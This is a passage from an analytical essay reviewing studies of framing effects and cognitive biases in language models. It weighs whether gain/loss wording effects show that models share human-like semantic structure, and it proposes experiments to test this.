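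Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models answer questions about beliefs correctly. They didn't test either idea. Another explanation is possible because they used problems that psychologists have discussed for decades. Those discussions usually explain the right answers to probability questions but mostly report what people choose on preference questions. A model that had learned more from such texts would answer probability questions more accurately and preference questions more like people do.

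Much of the apparent conflict between the findings of Bini and colleagues and those of Ge and colleagues comes from the models they tested. Bini and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, none of them reasoning models, so their trend applies to increasingly capable conversational models. Ge and colleagues also found that larger open models tended to be more human-like than smaller ones, although the larger models were also closer to the ideal agent.

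The tasks differ too. Ge and colleagues compare models with an agent that cares only about the average payoff. That agent would have no preference in the $1,000 problem, since every option averages $1,500. Bini and colleagues count a model as rational if it avoids risk in both versions. Reasoning models could therefore match the ideal agent in the first study and still give human-like answers in the second. Giving them the $1,000 problem with new amounts and an unfamiliar story would be a simple way to test this.

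Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases with instructions. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors increased rational answers to preference questions by only 4.3%. Giving them a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice was ineffective on the three questions related to prospect theory. On the same questions, giving them a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced rational answers by about 29%.

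### Thinking and emotion

Reasoning can also make a model more sensitive to some irrelevant influences. *Sparks of Rationality* found that models' preferences were more coherent when they reasoned before answering. Preferences are coherent if, for example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The small model Qwen3-4B, on which most of the detailed results are based, switched from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became higher.

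The researchers then induced emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by steering the model's hidden states toward it. When the prompt described fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. When it described anger, the model gambled more, even when the gamble's average payoff was lower than the sure amount. Steering usually had smaller and less reliable effects, but they were more like those of emotions in people. Steering toward fear made the model more cautious, but it still responded to the payoff.

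The two methods also changed the reasoning differently. When the prompt described fear, the model reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do and then did it, whereas steering made the reasoning itself sound frightened. The researchers found that, on many tasks, steering changed little beyond style in models that didn't reason. They conclude that the mechanisms that make models more rational also make them more sensitive to emotional manipulation.

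Describing an emotion to a model is a poor way to test framing, because the model can take "you are afraid" as an instruction to act afraid, while "400 people will die" contains no such instruction. The steering results are more relevant because they show that an emotional state inside a reasoning model can still affect its choices. Steering toward fear also made the model value larger gains less than proportionally, which is the kind of curve prospect theory uses to explain framing. It is not known whether this steering would also produce a framing gap.

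### Has the bias gone, or does reasoning override it?

If reasoning training removed framing effects but left a human-like semantic structure in place, that structure would not be enough to produce them. Neither condition is well established. The best evidence that framing effects disappear comes from gambles whose outcomes change, and no study seems to have compared a model's semantic structure with people's before and after reasoning training while also measuring its framing gap. Hwang and colleagues come closest because they examined both decisions and hidden states, but they tested three conversational models and didn't compare the models' semantic structure with people's.

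Even with such a study, a defender of the inheritance claim could reply that the bias is still there and reasoning overrides it. Dual-process theories similarly propose that people have a fast, associative response that favours one option, which slower deliberation can correct. On this view, semantic structure is enough to create a tendency, but the tendency doesn't always determine the choice.

A bias can certainly exist without changing the final answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In one task it chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials, whatever the wording. Yet loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 10.67 points. A researcher who looked only at the choices would have found no effect. (The shift was toward caution, the opposite of the usual human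 response to losses.)

If the override reply is right and reasoning suppresses a bias, switching reasoning off in the same model should bring the bias back, and allowing more reasoning should make it smaller. Kraishan found neither effect. GPT-5.1's average bias was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.30 with it, and Claude's didn't depend reliably on how long it reasoned. These results count against override as a general account of reasoning models, but they are only weak evidence about framing, because the framing effect in his five problems ran in the wrong direction and there was no human-like bias to suppress.

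A better test would give the disease problem, with new stories and numbers, to a model that shows no framing gap when it reasons. The reply would have good support if a gap appeared with reasoning switched off, or if the wording shifted the probabilities of the two options before reasoning began. If neither happened, the defender would need other evidence of a hidden bias. Without that requirement, the defender could explain away any missing framing effect, and no result could count against the claim that semantic structure is enough.

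## What would framing sensitivity prove about shared semantic structure?

On its own, a framing effect in a language model is weak evidence that the model organises meaning as people do, because the effect could have several other causes. The absence of a framing effect is also weak evidence that it doesn't. Better evidence would be a detailed pattern of effects that researchers could predict from the model's semantic structure and remove by altering that structure.

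### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from framing effects to semantic structure goes like this:

1. Changes in wording sway the model as they sway people.
2. We would expect this if a human-like semantic structure influenced the model's choices.
3. We would be less likely to see it if something else caused the model's answers.
4. So a human-like semantic structure probably influences the model's choices.

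The third premise is easy to leave out. Without it, the argument goes from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A", a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise arguments of this form in cognitive science. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) retells their example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, though one is digital and the other analog inside. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls the same mistake in AI research the ascription fallacy, which means explaining an AI system's output with the theory that explains similar output in people.

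In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement or a practical choice. As expected from research on people, every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested pleasure. On average, the models chose it more than twice as often.

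Sun and colleagues tested the theory that people do this because thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes them care more about quality and less about price. They could check for both changes in ten of the models, with five kinds of prompt each. Both changes occurred in only 26% of these 50 combinations, and in 12% both went the wrong way. The models made the expected choices, but mostly not for the reason the theory gives. The study had no human participants, so the comparison relies on the theory being right about people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found something similar when models learned from the results of earlier choices. Their overall choices looked human, but came from a strong tendency to follow the most recent results.

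### How much should a framing gap change our minds?

The third premise is a matter of degree, which a likelihood ratio measures. This ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. We multiply our earlier odds for the hypothesis by this ratio to get the new odds.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start with an even chance that shared semantic structure drives a model's answers, and that this would produce a framing gap with a probability of 0.8. If it isn't the cause, there is a 30% chance that the model recalls famous experiments, 30% that it imitates people's choices, 20% that it reacts to the format of the prompt, and 20% that it draws inferences from the speaker's words. If these would produce a gap with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the overall probability of a gap from other causes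 is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.75

The table compares this with a case in which other causes rarely produce a gap:

| Result | Probability if shared structure is the cause | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability of shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, when other causes rarely produce one | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| Gap, when other causes often produce one | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 52% |
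| No gap, when other causes often produce one | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 44% |

The same gap can therefore be strong evidence or almost none. Running the same prompt thousands more times would make us more certain that the gap exists, but wouldn't show what caused it. To identify the cause, we need a test for which the explanations predict different results.

### Recalling famous experiments

A model trained on text about the disease problem may repeat the answers people usually give. If so, the framing effect should shrink when the scenario is new to the model.

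Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model read either the disease problem or a problem with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. In half of the conditions, the prompt also named the psychological effect under study. The framing gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
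|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented scenario | 2 | 79 |

If the model had only been recalling the published percentages, the gap should have been larger for the disease problem. The same study shows such recall in a conformity experiment, where a group gives an obviously wrong answer before the model responds. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the group in 46% of trials with the textbook version but only 4% with invented content.

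But as Bose points out, the model may have learned generally what a framing experiment is supposed to show, and produced that result once the prompt named the experiment. Testing with new stories can't rule this out. When the prompt instead described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the gaps in the conditions that named the experiment reversed to −32 and −46 points. The words for gains and losses meant the same as before, so their meaning alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

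The results come from one model and one scenario of each kind. Without the name of the experiment, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, which could hide a weak framing effect. The gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found in six other models also appeared in less familiar stories, about storms and wildfires.

A stricter test would use effects that are absent from the literature. Researchers could give a model hundreds of new pairs of descriptions, record which ones change its answers, and only then test people on the same pairs. The model couldn't have read the results, because nobody would have collected them yet. (The argument from the missing decimal effect in choices about time is a weaker version of this idea.)

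### Imitating how people choose

Even if a model has never seen a particular problem, it may have learned from text that people tend to choose the safe option after certain phrases and the risky one after others. It would then reproduce people's behaviour without necessarily sharing the semantic structure behind it.

Models copy preferences that a prompt attributes to people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two equally valuable invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. When the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models favoured sure amounts in Tenits, although less strongly when doing so would cost them more. They also favoured Tenits when the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That second preference is no evidence of which currency people like, since anyone would rather have 12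 than 11 of equally valuable coins.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models scientific papers estimating that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as equal gains. The models' own aversion to losses followed the paper they had read, even when the paper described such aversion as a bias. This is less surprising given that the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. The studies also show that models copy from the prompt, which is easier to demonstrate than copying from training data.

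One possible test is to tell a model, falsely, that people gamble when they read about lives saved and play it safe when they read about deaths. A model that imitates people should reverse its choices, but so might one that takes the report as a hint about what the researcher wants. A more convincing but expensive test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, with descriptions of people's risky choices removed from one copy's data. If the distances between words were similar in both copies but only the unfiltered copy showed a framing gap, imitation would be the better explanation.

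### Saying "no", and choosing by position

Some apparent framing effects could come from the answer format. Suppose one version of the disease problem asks, "Should we gamble instead of saving 200 people for certain?" and the other asks, "Should we let 400 people die for certain instead of gambling?" A model that always says "no" chooses the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Its framing gap is 100 percentage points, even if the words "saving" and "die" have no effect on it.

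*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how people and four models judged moral decisions. Some questions came from Reddit posts asking whether the writer would be wrong to do something, and the researchers also asked about not doing it. According to 404 Media, "yes" and "no" answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, which tended to say "no" whatever the question was.

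Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated what causes this. Someone who answers "yes" picks a word, picks an option in a particular position on the page, and affirms what the question asks. An ordinary yes-or-no question can't separate these. Huang therefore asked about the same 20 moral dilemmas in different forms:

- The question asked whether the model approved of an action or opposed it.
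- Either "yes" or "no" came first in the list of answers.
- In some versions, neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no".

The study included about 1.35 million trials of ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with 23 reasoning settings. Huang measured each influence on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no influence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest total bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had hardly any preference for affirming or denying what the question asked. With reasoning, its total bias was 0.70 closer to zero.

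With neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question asked, even though its total bias of −0.08 made it seem almost unbiased. The usual test can miss this kind of bias, for example if an aversion to the word "yes" cancels it out.

To rule out these habits, a framing experiment should vary the order of the options, their labels and the direction of the question separately from the gain or loss wording. Alternatively, it can let the model answer in its own words. In Huang's study, the models made a clear choice in 97.5% of such answers, and judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of their classifications.

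Chandramouli and Gernand put their options in random order and didn't ask yes-or-no questions, so biases tied to option order or yes-or-no answers are unlikely to explain the gaps they found. In tests of the newer model Gemma 4, *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that semantic framing had about four times as much influence as presentation order.

### Reacting to any change in the prompt

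Models can also react to changes that don't alter a question's meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". If framing effects are only a form of this instability, paraphrases within the same frame should change as many answers as a switch from gains to losses, and the changes shouldn't favour one direction. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) also distinguishes general sensitivity to prompts, which makes answers inconsistent, from framing, which biases them in a particular direction.

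General instability doesn't explain the best evidence on risky choices. All six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models shifted in the same direction as people, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each model's direction were random and independent. The real chance is higher because the models learned from overlapping text, but each model also showed a framing gap in both the original and the mirrored scenarios. The value frames in *Framing Matters* likewise changed more decisions than paraphrases did.

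Human-like semantics also requires a model to change its answer when a small change in wording changes the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) by rewording 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts. For example, they changed cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" to cutting it off "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

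Over all 30 items, the rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points. The change was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more for the original descriptions, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones.

These models are old, and they may have treated some of the odder sentences as typing errors despite being told not to. Still, the result shows why framing effects alone aren't enough to establish shared semantic structure. A model that responds to familiar phrases instead of their meaning could change its answer when only the wording changes, and also fail to change it when the facts do.

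### Drawing conclusions from the speaker's words

A model may also treat the choice of words as evidence, as people do when they infer something from how a speaker frames an option (information leakage). This alternative explanation is the hardest to distinguish from shared semantics because the model would need human-like knowledge of when people use which words, but wouldn't need to organize concepts as people do.

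An effect based on inference should disappear if the prompt says that a coin toss decided the wording, or that the speaker always uses the same kind of description. If a butcher always states the percentage of fat, readers can't infer his opinion of the meat from "25% fat".

Direct evidence on whether models make such inferences from frames is scarce. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) compared a model's scores for possible descriptions with a formal theory of how cooperative speakers choose their words, and found no clear match. But it tested the model as a speaker, while framing concerns what a listener concludes. A model could be better in one role than in the other.

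### Would a model that isn't swayed lack human-like semantics?

A model's framing sensitivity would not prove whether it shares human semantic structure, because people who share the same concepts differ in how easily wording sways them. In the beef-label experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, fewer than half of the participants showed the effect, though the others presumably understood "lean" and "fat" the same way.

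Framing effects can also depend on what people know about the subject. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true when presented in different ways, such as emotionally or authoritatively. The presentation affected how often people accepted false claims, but only when they were familiar with the topic. This is a broader kind of framing than gains and losses, and the statistical evidence isn't strong, but the result also suggests that susceptibility to framing depends on more than knowing what words mean.

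A model can also be susceptible without showing it. Huang describes the effect of a question's form with a formula that works equally well for gain and loss wording. Let θ be how much the model prefers the sure option, m how far the wording shifts this preference, and s how gradually its choices change as its preference changes. The probability of choosing the sure option is then:

- Gain wording: 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))
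- Loss wording: 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1 (invented values). If the model has no preference between the options (θ = 0), it chooses the sure option 88% of the time under gain wording and 12% under loss wording, a gap of 76 percentage points. If it strongly prefers the sure option (θ = 0.8), it chooses that option more than 99% of the time under both wordings, and the gap is only about a quarter of a point, even though the wording shifts its preference just as much.

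Huang found examples of both a small bias and a hidden one. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had an average bias near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the formula suggests it had two large pulls in opposite directions. Jev is a similar case because it always chose certainty even though its probabilities shifted with the frame.

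A model with human-like semantics can also avoid a framing effect by calculating, as reasoning models may do. Measuring a model's semantics directly is therefore better than inferring them from the absence of a framing effect.

### What would a convincing result look like?

The best evidence would be agreement with people on many separate items, predicted in advance from the model's semantic distances, that disappears when researchers alter those distances inside the model. For attribute framing, the experiment could work like this:

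1. Write a few hundred new pairs of equivalent labels, such as "90% on time" and "10% late".
2. Measure how far apart the two labels in each pair are in the model's hidden states, along the direction for good and bad. Collect people's ratings of the same labels to check that the model's distances are human-like.
3. Use these distances to predict how much each pair will change the model's judgments, and publish the predictions.
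4. Ask people and the model to judge the products under both labels, with the answer format varied and a statement that a coin toss decided the wording.
5. Move the hidden states for the two labels closer together and repeat the test. As a control, make equally large changes in random directions.

If shared semantic structure causes the effect, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the last three columns give the difference between the two ratings on a 100-point scale):

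| Labels | Distance in the model | People | Model | Model after moving the labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% lean / 25% fat | 0.8 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| 90% on time / 10% late | 0.5 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| 60% cotton / 40% polyester | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Other explanations could match one or two of these columns by chance, but would be unlikely to match all of them. Suppose the complete pattern has a probability of 0.3 if shared structure is the cause, since the experiment could fail for many reasons, and 0.01 otherwise. Observing the pattern would then give a likelihood ratio of 30, which would raise a 50% prior probability of shared structure to 97%.

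The researchers would also need to check that the altered model still interprets the labels correctly, for example by asking it how much fat is in beef that is 75% lean. If it answers incorrectly, the framing effect may have disappeared because the change damaged the model. Increasing some distances and reducing others would be an even better test, because random damage is unlikely to make particular framing effects larger.

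Such a test should compare models with people's average answers, because predicting individuals is a different and harder problem. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with "digital twins", models set up to answer as a particular person would. People showed a clear framing effect on average, but the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers to the framing problem was between −0.03 and 0.04 for all six models.

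The closest study is about everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models simple questions about cause and effect. In one, coffee is on the table and someone turns on the stove. Most people (79%) correctly said the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% answered correctly when the question was about stew. The models' mistakes also depended on such details and tended to occur on the same questions as people's.

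Studdiford and Lupyan then identified the attention heads that responded most to irrelevant content (such as a change from a painting to a mountain) and those that responded most to relevant relations (such as a change from north to south). Disabling the irrelevant-content heads reduced the models' item-by-item agreement with people more than disabling the relation heads or randomly selected heads did. It also reduced accuracy more, so some of the lost agreement may just reflect damage to the models.

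That study shows that researchers can trace item-by-item agreement to particular parts of a model. It didn't predict the agreement from semantic distances or test framing effects. The proposed experiment suits product labels better than the disease problem, where valence alone can't explain the effect.

### What does this say about a model's preferences?

A framing effect doesn't show that a model feels losses. The semantic explanations don't require feeling, since the word "die" only has to change the calculation that leads to the answer. The models that Yechiam and Tarabeih tested became more loss-averse after reading that people are loss-averse. Even the experiments in which hidden valence changed a model's choice don't show whether the model experiences anything.

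A model swayed by wording can still have preferences, since people are swayed by wording too and still have them. Having a preference here only means reliably favouring some outcomes over others.

There is evidence that models do this. Huang had models rate the acceptability of actions in 24 different forms. Their ratings ranged over most of the scale from −1 to 1 across dilemmas, but typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms for a single dilemma. The ratings also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the decisions that models stated in their own words. In the shopping experiment by Sun and colleagues, doubling the premium product's relative price made models choose it 15 percentage points less often, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often.

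The disease problem is a poor test of such preferences because its options are evenly matched. A researcher could learn more by changing the number of people the sure option saves until the model chooses each option half the time. If this happened at 180 survivors under gain wording and 230 under loss wording (invented numbers), switching the wording would affect the model's choices as much as changing the number of survivors by 50. The model would still prefer saving 300 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600 under both wordings.
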